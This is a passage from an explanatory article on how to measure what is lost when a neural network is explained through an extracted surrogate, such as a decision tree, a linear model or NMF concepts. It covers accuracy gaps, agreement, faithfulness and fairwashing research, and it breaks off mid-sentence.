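# Accuracy and fidelity lost when a neural network is explained through an extracted representation

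## What is compared: accuracy, agreement and mechanism

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word, through a very large number of simple calculations. Engineers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs come close to the correct ones. The trained network may predict very well and still be almost impossible to interpret, because hardly any of those numbers has an obvious meaning by itself.

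Researchers often explain a neural network by extracting a more readable representation from it. This may be a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions about the input), a set of scores for named concepts such as "striped", or a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at once. Researchers can then make predictions using the representation and measure how much worse they are than the network's own. Papers often present a small drop in performance as evidence that the representation captures what the network learned. The strength of that evidence depends on what was compared, and papers use overlapping names for several different comparisons.

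### Predicting through an extract

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. In an image classifier, the last layer, called the final classifier or head, computes a score for each possible label from the previous layer's activations. The label with the highest score is the network's top prediction.

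Language models fit the same description if each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) is treated as a label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a typical language model as a stack of blocks, each with an attention part that mixes information across tokens and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that then transforms the activations at each token separately. The MLPs are harder to interpret because a single neuron in them fires for unrelated inputs, which is why researchers are interested in fitting a more interpretable substitute and studying that instead.

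In its simplest form the arrangement looks like this:

```
The network alone:      input → activations → output
Through the extract:    input → activations → extract → output
```

Extracted representations can stand in for different parts of a network. A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs maps inputs directly to labels without using the network's activations. Concept scores usually replace the activations near the end of the network as the input to a classifier. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In splicing, researchers put this rewritten version back into the middle of the larger network and run the remaining layers on it. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it replaces part of the network's computation. Anthropic's paper *Circuit Tracing* uses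 the term "replacement model" for a language model whose MLPs have been swapped for such components.

In any of these cases, scores on the training examples are a poor guide to performance on new ones. A large enough tree could memorise the network's answer to every training image and still get the next image wrong. Researchers therefore measure on examples kept out of training, called held-out data or the test set.

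### Accuracy gap, output fidelity, mechanistic faithfulness

The most familiar measure is the accuracy gap, which compares how well the network and the extract predict the true labels. It is the network's accuracy minus the accuracy obtained through the extract, in percentage points. Loss recovered, a common score for sparse autoencoders, is similar because it also measures error against the right answer, which for a language model is the token that came next.

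Output fidelity is how closely the outputs obtained through the extract match the network's own, whether or not those are correct. Its simplest measure is agreement, the share of inputs on which the two give the same top prediction. Finer measures such as KL divergence compare the full probability distributions over the labels. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, fits decision trees to networks and reports accuracy and agreement separately on test sets. An extract that corrects one of the network's mistakes gains accuracy but loses agreement, because it describes the network slightly less well.

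An extract is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms can put a list in order and the ordered list does not reveal which of them ran. The usual test is to change an intermediate step and observe the effect. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a case in which researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A readable stand-in for the model showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a California one in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had played no part in the model's own computation, the swap should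 not have had that effect. Šekrst and Geld note that the manipulated features still belonged to the stand-in, so the test reduces the reliance on it but does not remove it.

An extract that takes exactly the network's steps gives exactly its outputs, and an extract that gives exactly its outputs has exactly its accuracy. But equal accuracy does not establish equal outputs, as the arithmetic further down shows, and equal outputs do not establish equal steps. For example, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders route the computation differently when they are trained only to make the spliced model's outputs match the original's. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat it as normal for a simple proxy such as a tree to work differently from its target.

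### Frozen and retrained heads

When an extract replaces activations partway through a network, either a frozen head or a retrained head can turn it into a prediction. A frozen head is the network's own later layers, unchanged. A retrained head is a new classifier that researchers fit to the extract and use in place of those layers.

If a frozen head, trained on the original activations, still performs well on the extract, then the extract has kept the information that the network's later layers rely on. A good score from a retrained head is weaker evidence about the network. It shows that the labels can be predicted from the extract, but the new classifier is free to use the features in ways the network never did. Suppose a network distinguishes zebras from horses mainly by the background, although its activations also carry information about stripes. An extract that keeps only the stripes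 would score badly with the frozen head. With a retrained head, it might match the network's accuracy and wrongly suggest that the network relies on stripes.

Testing an extract with the frozen head can also be too harsh. If the extract holds all the right information but rescales or rotates it, the old layers may process it incorrectly. A small amount of retraining can change the score considerably. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) pruned the MLP neurons of the language model Gemma 3 4B and used the remaining neurons directly as the readable stand-in. Without any training, the outputs were far from the original model's, and the reconstruction error exceeded the variance of the activations, which is worse than always guessing their average. Keeping the same neurons but fitting a single linear map to the pruned layer's output brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders,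 the standard method, though the reconstruction error stayed substantially higher than theirs. This test falls between using a frozen head and retraining it, because the map was trained but the head was not.

Training a new head on the true labels favours accuracy over agreement with the network, and training it on the network's outputs does the reverse. With true labels, the extract can be more accurate than the network, which makes the accuracy gap negative. Because a retrained head changes the classifier as well as the representation, the cleaner comparison is with the same kind of head trained on the original activations.

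### One point of accuracy, twenty points of agreement

If a network labels 900 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, and predictions made through the extracted representation are correct on 890, the accuracy gap is 1 percentage point. Whether a gap of 10 images could be due to chance is a separate question for significance tests. The accuracy gap also doesn't determine how often the two give the same label.

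Two predictions for an image can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. The network makes 100 errors and the extract 110, so their predictions differ on at most 210 images and agree on at least 790. Agreement falls to this lower limit of 79% when they have no errors in common.

Agreement can be at most 99%. The network is right on 900 of the 1,000 images and the extract on only 890, so on at least 10 images the network is right and the extract is wrong. They disagree on those 10, so they can agree on at most 990. Agreement reaches 99% when the extract repeats all 100 of the network's errors, with the same wrong labels, and makes 10 more of its own.

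Agreement can fall anywhere between these extremes. If the two are both wrong on *s* images and give the same wrong label on *m* of them, they are both right on 790 + *s* images and agree on 790 + *s* + *m*.

| Errors in common | Same wrong label | Both right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 790 | 79% |
| 50 | 50 | 840 | 89% |
| 100 | 0 | 890 | 89% |
| 100 | 100 | 890 | 99% |

The accuracy gap is 1 point in every row.

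Several papers derive versions of these limits. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove that in two-class problems the share of conflicting predictions is at most twice the better model's error rate plus the gap between the two error rates, which here gives 2 × 10 + 1 = 21%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) derives both ends, 1 − |*p* − *q*| and |*p* + *q* − 1| for accuracies *p* and *q*, which give the same 99% and 79%. However, it counts the images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, even if their wrong labels differ, so in the third row of the table its measure would be 99% while agreement is 89%. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, show a similar limit for language models compressed to lower numerical precision. If the original and the compressed model are both 60% accurate, the questions that both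 answer correctly may be anything from 20% to 60% of the total. Matching accuracy constrains agreement less when the network is less accurate.

Extracted models are usually trained to imitate the network, but their agreement with it can still fall well below the maximum that the difference in accuracy allows. Craven and Shavlik's tree for a heart-disease data set came close to that maximum. It was 2.7 points less accurate than its network and agreed with it on 94.1% of test cases. Their tree for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where transcription begins, had a similar accuracy gap of 3.0 points but agreed with its network on only 85.7%. Models that aren't trained to imitate each other can disagree often even when their accuracy is similar. On a data set about criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was 1% less accurate than the most accurate linear model and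 gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of the people. This is a worst case for that data set rather than a typical figure, because they were searching for the model that conflicted most.

Agreement also needs a baseline. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that two accurate classifiers often agree because both are usually right. If the errors of the network and the extract in the 1,000-image example were independent, both would be right on 80.1% of images (0.90 × 0.89) and both wrong on 1.1%. Agreement of 81% would therefore not show that the extract had captured anything specific to this network. The same calculation puts the chance level at about 80.5% for the promoter tree and 72% for the heart-disease tree, so the promoter tree's 85.7% agreement is only about 5 percentage points above chance.

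### What authors mean by fidelity

Papers use the word "fidelity" for different comparisons. *Hide-and-Seek* (Tagaris and Stafylopatis, 2020) defines it as the interpretable model's performance divided by the original model's, so a model that drops from 60% to 50% accuracy on becoming interpretable has a fidelity of 83.3%. On the 1,000 images this ratio is 890/900, or 98.9%, and it would be the same in every row of the table because it only expresses the accuracy gap as a ratio. Yang and colleagues distinguish an explanation's fidelity from its predictive power on the task, but report that existing work on proxy models mainly judges fidelity by the difference in prediction performance, which is again the accuracy gap.

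Craven and Shavlik use "fidelity" to mean agreement. This usage is still current. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measures "replacement model fidelity" by agreement on the most probable next token and by KL divergence.

Work on heatmaps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction, measures fidelity differently. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Good is your Explanation?* that researchers delete the pixels the explanation marks as important and measure how far the network's score falls. Fel and colleagues also note that an explanation can have high fidelity to a predictor that guesses at random. Similarly, an extract may agree perfectly with a useless network. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), writing from the US Food and Drug Administration in *Evaluating Explainability*, also use deletion tests, but they define fidelity as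 the match between an explanation and the model's underlying mechanisms, and give "faithfulness" as another name for it.

"Faithfulness" has no settled meaning either. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) judges it by outputs. A circuit, a small part of a model's connections, is faithful if researchers can disable everything outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Ladner and Althoff judge it by activations, calling a stand-in for the network faithful if its largest reconstruction error at a layer stays small over a whole set of altered inputs. Olah's "mechanistic faithfulness" concerns whether the stand-in computes its outputs by the same steps as the network.

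From here on, "output fidelity" means that the extract's outputs match the network's, and "mechanistic faithfulness" means that their intermediate steps match. Agreement is the simplest measure of output fidelity. A ratio or difference of accuracies counts as neither, regardless of its name in the original paper.

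## Decision trees and linear models fitted to a network's outputs

One way to extract a readable model from a network is to use only its outputs and ignore its activations. The network labels a set of inputs, and a standard learning algorithm fits a decision tree or a linear model to those labels as though they were the correct answers. Researchers call the fitted model a surrogate. Because it is fitted only to match the network's outputs, the case for it depends almost entirely on how often its labels agree with the network's.

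### How TREPAN builds a tree

Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of data as a tree grows. Every question divides the training examples into smaller groups, so the algorithm has to choose the questions near the bottom from only a few examples each. Craven and Shavlik got round this in their algorithm, TREPAN, by using the network as an oracle, a source of labels for any input at all, including invented ones. The algorithm works as follows:

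1. The network labels the training examples, and its labels replace the true ones. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where a new question could improve agreement the most. It scores each leaf *n* as reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)), where reach(*n*) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(*n*) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs.
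3. It gathers at least 1,000 examples for that leaf. If too few training examples arrive there, it invents more by drawing each feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeping only to the answers already given higher up the tree. The network labels these inputs too.
4. It finds the yes-or-no question about a single feature that best separates the network's classes. It then tries to extend this into an *m*-of-*n* question, which tests whether at least *m* out of *n* conditions hold (for example, at least two of "*a*", "not *b*" and "*c*"). The search adds one condition at a time and either leaves *m* alone or raises it by one.
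5. A new leaf remains a leaf if nearly all the inputs that reach it belong to one class. In the experiments, this meant a probability below 5% that the commonest class made up less than 95% of them. Growth also stops once the tree has 15 questions.

Drawing each feature separately can produce combinations of values that never occur in reality, and the tree may use some of its 15 splits to match the network on them.

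Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. For comparison, they ran C4.5 and ID2-of-3, two algorithms that learned trees from the true labels without a network. ID2-of-3, like TREPAN, uses *m*-of-*n* questions. All figures are percentages on held-out examples.

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
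| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees are 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than their networks. They are more accurate than both ordinary trees on every data set, although their advantage on promoters is not statistically significant. They are also compact. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for the C4.5 tree.

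A small accuracy gap matters more on some of these data sets than on others. The extracted tree is 2.7 points less accurate than the network on both heart disease and protein-coding DNA. The heart-disease network beat the better ordinary tree by 9.9 points, and the extracted tree kept 7.2 of them. The protein-coding network led by only 3.2 points, and the extracted tree kept 0.5. That extracted tree is missing most of what the network had learned that an ordinary tree had not, even though it agrees with the network on 92.4% of examples. If their errors were independent, they would still agree on about 86.5%.

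### Trees from actively sampled inputs

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, also let the model label invented inputs, but drew those inputs more realistically. Their algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians (overlapping bell-shaped clusters) to the training data, which preserves some of the correlations between features. At each leaf, it samples new inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies the questions on the path to that leaf, then adds whichever question most reduces the mixing of classes. They prove that, with enough samples, the result converges to the tree that this greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. The theorem shows that enough samples eliminate sampling error, but not that a tree of that size will match the network.

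Their baseline was CART, a standard tree algorithm, fitted to the network's labels on the original training inputs. Unlike C4.5 in the TREPAN experiments, it learned from the same network as the extracted tree, so the comparison isolates the benefit of extra queries. The table gives their results for classification networks, including three from a longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017). The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

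| Data set | Network against true labels | Extracted tree against network | CART tree against network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin | 0.795 | 0.913 | 0.905 |

The extra queries raised the score every time, but by no more than 0.033. Wine origin is the only data set here with scores for the trees against the true labels. On it, the extracted tree scored 0.755 and the CART tree 0.751.

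Sampling made a larger difference to stability. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and counted how often two trees had the same question in the same position. With 20,000 samples, their trees matched on 67% of questions, against 25% for an older method that also generates inputs but discards those that don't reach the right leaf. Even with the better method, a third of the questions depended on the random draw, so no single question can be taken as a fact about the model.

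Trees like these can still expose large faults. In one test, the researchers trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and wrongly included the time until it returned as a feature. That feature appeared in all ten extracted trees. However, extracted trees can miss weaker dependences. When the researchers extracted trees from ten forests that predicted students' grades, gender appeared in seven of the trees. The forests behind those seven trees gave average predictions for male and female students that differed by 0.49 points out of 20. The difference was still 0.25 points in the other three forests, even though their extracted trees did not include gender.

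### When the extract is better than the network

Bastani and colleagues hold that a closer approximation of a model is a better interpretation of it, even if the model performs badly. Other work on extraction has tried to maximise both agreement with the network and accuracy on the true labels. Zhou (2004) showed in *Rule Extraction* that these goals conflict, because rules that correct one of the network's mistakes no longer agree with it there. Rules that agreed perfectly with the network would have exactly the network's accuracy, yet several researchers had found that their rules generalised better than the network they came from.

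Zhou's solution was to separate two kinds of rule extraction. Rule extraction *using* neural networks treats the network as a tool for producing a readable and accurate classifier, so it doesn't matter whether the classifier agrees with the network. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand a particular network, so agreement is essential and accuracy is irrelevant.

For someone with the second aim, an extracted representation that is more accurate than its network is a bad sign. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 examples correctly and the rules extracted from it label 93 correctly. The rules must then disagree with the network on at least three examples that the network gets wrong, so they fail to reproduce errors that anyone checking the network would want to find. For TREPAN's heart-disease tree, the relevant figure is therefore its 94.1% agreement with the network, since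 the 2.7-point accuracy gap isn't evidence about the network either way.

Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, extends the argument to systems that act, such as a program that drives a simulated car. A small error by the surrogate can put the car somewhere the original would never have taken it. The surrogate has had no training there, so its errors build up. Bewley describes decision trees for driving that matched the original's actions over 99.9% of the time on test data but were only about half as good at avoiding crashes as medium-sized trees. Bastani and colleagues report a similar case with trees they extracted from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Their own tree agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test cases and the CART tree on 83.8%. When the trees did the balancing, their own tree earned a reward of 190 and the CART tree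 35.6, compared with 200 for the controller.

### The linearity score

When a network predicts a quantity, such as a price, exact agreement is too strict a test. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, fits a linear model *g* to the outputs of a network *f* and measures the match with a "linearity score":

```
λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))
```

The score is the R-squared between the network and the surrogate, the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the two models' outputs to the variance of the network's output. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the network's average output scores 0.

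Eshbaugh computed it for a synthetic curve (*y* = *x* sin *x* plus noise) and three real data sets on medical insurance costs, concrete strength and California house values. The other columns give R-squared against the true values for the network, the surrogate and a plain linear model trained on the true values.

| Data set | Plain linear model | Network | Linear surrogate | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
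| Synthetic | −0.008 | 0.976 | −0.014 | −0.011 |
| Insurance costs | 0.784 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.919 |
| Concrete | 0.594 | 0.859 | 0.582 | 0.666 |
| California housing | 0.576 | 0.791 | 0.566 | 0.697 |

On insurance costs, the linear surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's output but has none of the network's advantage over the plain linear model. Eshbaugh concludes that this advantage comes from the remaining nonlinear variation, which a linear surrogate can't express.

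A linear surrogate has almost no room to improve on the plain linear model, which already has the smallest squared error on the training data that any linear model can have. TREPAN's trees could beat ordinary trees because tree-learning algorithms don't find the best possible tree, and extra labelled examples help them find a better one.

The experiment is more useful as a guide to interpreting λ. If a network's remaining errors are pure noise, the surrogate's R-squared on the true values is λ times the network's. For the three real data sets, this formula predicts 0.80, 0.57 and 0.55, close to the reported 0.78, 0.58 and 0.57. It also implies that a surrogate for the insurance network needs a λ of about 0.90 to equal the plain linear model, so a λ of 0.92, though it sounds high, means the surrogate is only slightly more accurate than that baseline.

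In *Faithful to What?* (2026), Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the California data by income and tested on the tails as well. The errors below are root mean squared errors in units of $100,000.

| Incomes | λ | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

λ is almost the same for the middle and the highest incomes, but the network is much more accurate than the surrogate in the middle and less accurate at the top. For the lowest incomes λ falls by more than half, while the surrogate's disadvantage shrinks. The top tail is an instance of Zhou's problem. The network's error nearly doubles there, and someone who judged the network by its surrogate would expect a much milder failure.

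### Rudin's objection and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects surrogates for high-stakes decisions such as parole and medical treatment. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that "explanations must be wrong." If a surrogate matched its model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who can't tell which tenth has no reason to trust the surrogate or the model. Rudin recommends training a readable model instead. One example is a three-rule model, based only on age and number of past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use widely.

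Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong if taken literally. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a network's parameters into a list of rules that gives the same prediction as the network on every input. Such cases are consistent with Rudin's argument, since the rule list could then replace the network. However, it is hard to keep an exact extract short enough to read. Craven and Shavlik note that some networks need very large trees for high agreement. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to produce explanations that are both interpretable and exactly faithful.

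The argument about the wrong tenth is also weaker for single predictions than for general claims. Anyone with access to the network can run it on the case in question and check whether its label matches the surrogate's. A claim like "the network ignores gender" cannot be checked this way because it covers every input.

Defenders of surrogates and similar methods mostly accept that the explanations are approximate but argue that they are still useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often differ from the process behind their judgements. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw heatmaps, and another in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output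 would change with its input. The second result is more relevant to understanding the model, since an explanation might improve decisions without describing the network correctly.

Oh defends approximate explanations on the grounds that a scientist may care less about the network than about the disease or material it was trained on. The scientist can use an approximate explanation to form hypotheses and then test them by experiment. In Zhou's terms, this is extraction *using* a network. Experiments can confirm a hypothesis even if the explanation was not true of the network, so this defence doesn't support claims about what the network learned.

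Rudin has another objection, which neither defence answers and which would apply even if the surrogate matched every prediction. Bastani and colleagues wrote that a tree which approximates a model well mirrors its computation. Rudin replies that a surrogate can make nearly identical predictions from entirely different features. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. A linear model could use race to compensate for nonlinear effects it cannot fit. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

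### Fairwashing

In Rudin's example, the surrogate may have shown a dependence on race that the model lacked. The reverse error is possible too, and someone can produce it on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that has to explain an unfair model to the people suing it and looks for a surrogate that makes the model seem fair. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

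```
(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × length
```

where β sets how much fairness counts, and λ is now a penalty for long lists. From the many lists it found, the researchers kept those at most half as unfair as the model and chose the one with the highest agreement.

On census data about income, a random forest had an unfairness between men and women of 0.13. The rule list chosen to explain it had an unfairness of 0.058 and agreed with it on 90.8% of people. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the random forest and the least important in the rule list. On ProPublica's data about reoffending, unfairness between racial groups fell from 0.17 in the random forest to 0.080 in the rule list, but the two agreed on only 74.8% of people, which might have made an auditor suspicious.

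A surrogate can hide a model's bias while disagreeing with the model on few cases. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the model's approval rate is 16 percentage points higher for one than for the other. A surrogate that differs from the model only by approving a further 16% of the disadvantaged group shows no gap. Those people are 8% of the total, so the surrogate still agrees with the model on 92% of cases. Real surrogates are more constrained, because a short list of rules can't single out arbitrary people.

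In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack with four data sets, several definitions of fairness and more types of model, including deep neural networks. They always found a linear surrogate less than half as unfair as the model, with agreement above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit default and 81% on reoffending. The credit result is the least worrying because the original credit models had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04. Surrogates fitted without a fairness constraint agreed with the models only slightly more often, so an auditor couldn't recognise the fairwashed ones by a drop in agreement.

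Testing the surrogates on new data or against updated models didn't reliably expose the manipulation either. The surrogates agreed with the models they explained about as often, and were about as unfair, on people outside the group they were built for. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of the income data also agreed with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that agreement might be lower within particular subgroups, but they didn't test this.

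They tested a way to estimate the risk in advance by computing how widely unfairness varies among all surrogates that reach a given level of agreement with the model. If even the fairest of these surrogates is about as unfair as the model, a company can't use one with that level of agreement to hide the model's bias. The range was wider on the income data than on the reoffending data, which is consistent with the attack having been easier on the income data.

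## Image classifiers run through factorised concepts

A surrogate fitted only to a network's outputs may reproduce them using entirely different features from the network's. One way to reduce that risk is to keep most of the network. The network computes its activations, researchers rewrite them as a small number of concepts, and the network's later layers turn the rewritten version into a prediction. Zhang, Miller and colleagues (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Later papers call their method invertible concept-based explanations, or ICE. It is invertible because the concepts can be converted back into activations, which lets researchers measure what the rewriting lost.

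### Factorising a layer's activations

The classifiers here are convolutional networks, which hold one number per channel at each position on a grid laid over the image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the main network in the study, has a 7 by 7 grid and 2,048 channels. After that layer, the network only averages each channel over the grid and uses a linear classifier to compute a score for each class.

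ICE works as follows:

1. The network processes training images from one class. Their activations go into a table *V*, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel.
2. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables, *S* and *P*, that contain no negative numbers and whose product is as close to *V* as possible. Each row of *P* is a concept direction, a pattern across the channels. Each row of *S* holds the concept scores for one position. The residual *U* is whatever the concepts miss, so *V* = *SP* + *U*.
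3. For a new image, *P* stays fixed and the algorithm finds the scores that fit best.
4. The reconstruction *SP* replaces the activations, and the frozen head computes the class scores from it.

ICE shows what a concept means by displaying the training images that score highest on it, with the relevant regions highlighted, but the viewer has to name the concept.

Suppose a tiny network has two positions and three channels, and ICE has already learned two concepts from other images. A new image gives:

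```
    V             S           P             U
[3  1  0]      [2  0]     [1  1  0]     [1 -1  0]
[1  1  4]  =   [1  4]  ×  [0  0  1]  +  [0  0  0]
```

The activations average (2, 1, 2) over the two positions, and the reconstruction averages (1.5, 1.5, 2). Suppose the head computes the zebra score as 3*a* + *b* + *c* and the horse score as *a* + 4*b* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the three averages.

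| Input to the frozen head | Zebra score | Horse score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 9 | 8 | Zebra |
| Reconstruction | 8 | 9.5 | Horse |

The first concept treats the first two channels as equal, but the head relies on the difference between them to tell zebras from horses. Because the head is linear, the reconstruction's zebra score of 8 splits exactly into 6 from the first concept and 2 from the second. The network's own score was 9, and the missing 1 is in the residual, which the explanation leaves out.

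### Changed labels and relative error

Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways, where *f* is the network and *f̂* is the same network run through the reconstruction:

```
Classification fidelity = share of images where f(x) and f̂(x) give the same label
Relative error          = Σ |f(x) − f̂(x)| / Σ f(x)
```

The first measure, agreement, comes from Craven and Shavlik. The second, relative error, uses the score of the true class. In the example, the image counts as a disagreement, and its relative error is 1/9, or 11%. Agreement stays the same when the scores change but the label doesn't. Relative error leaves out rival classes, so it doesn't reflect the rise in the horse score.

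ResNet-50 by itself is 76.15% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 concepts per class and compared NMF with principal component analysis (PCA) and *k*-means clustering. With all three methods, agreement rose and relative error fell as they added concepts. PCA did best on both measures and clustering did worst. NMF was close behind PCA, though the gap grew with the number of concepts. With 30 or more concepts, they reported an accuracy drop of 2% to 5% for NMF and PCA.

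The test was easier than ordinary ImageNet classification. Each set of concepts came from images of a single class, so choosing the right set requires knowing the image's class already. The researchers also counted only the top five classes as possible answers. The 2% to 5% figure therefore measures how well the concepts preserve a choice among a few close candidates, and a stand-alone classifier built from them could do much worse.

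PCA had higher fidelity, but its concepts were harder for people to interpret. Zhang and colleagues showed 157 people images with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The third row uses CUB, a data set of 200 bird species on which the network is 84.19% accurate.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
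| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. NMF can only add directions together, whereas PCA can also subtract them, which lets PCA fit the activations closely with directions that mean little individually. Clustering replaces the activations at each position with the centre of the nearest cluster, so its concepts are readable but its reconstructions are crude.

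### The number of concepts

Adding a concept never increases the smallest residual a factorisation can achieve, because the extra concept can go unused. With 2,048 concepts, one for each channel of ResNet-50's last layer, the residual would be zero, but the explanation would just be the list of channels that researchers already couldn't interpret.

The explanation becomes long well before that point. Thirty concepts for each of 1,000 classes makes 30,000 concepts to inspect, and Zhang and colleagues cite the limits of short-term memory as a reason to use few. Their human study used 10 concepts per class and showed only the five with the largest weights. The evidence that people can read the concepts therefore comes from smaller sets than the evidence that accuracy falls by only 2% to 5%. NMF also recomputes all its directions whenever the number of concepts changes, so the larger set is not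 just the smaller one with concepts added.

More recent results suggest that larger sets of concepts may be less work for a reader than their size implies. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50, using a newer form of NMF. As the number grew, importance became more concentrated in a few concepts, so a reader might safely skip most of the set. However, the measure of concentration would also rise if the added concepts did nothing. On ImageNet, fidelity scores based on deleting and reinserting concepts improved little beyond 25 concepts.

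### Low reconstruction error, different predictions

Ordinary NMF tries only to reproduce the activations, and nothing in its objective refers to the network's predictions. FACE adds a second term:

```
½ × (squared reconstruction error) + λ × KL(original prediction ‖ prediction from reconstruction)
```

Here λ sets the weight on matching the network's output probabilities. Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and with CRAFT, which applies NMF to cropped pieces of images. They used only images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy on the reconstructions equals agreement with the network's original labels. FACE preserved every label in the classes they plotted, while CRAFT preserved 40% of labels in the class "Train".

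The table gives their results for the network ResNet-34 with 25 concepts. COCO contains everyday scenes and CelebA contains faces.

| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 |
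| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 |

ICE always has the lowest reconstruction error but never the lowest KL divergence, and on ImageNet the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. Even FACE's KL divergence of 0.220 on ImageNet isn't negligible. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, the reconstruction could shift up to 33% of the probability from some labels to others on average.

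Bhusal and colleagues conclude from this kind of result that low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions". For a given network, that is too strong. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

```
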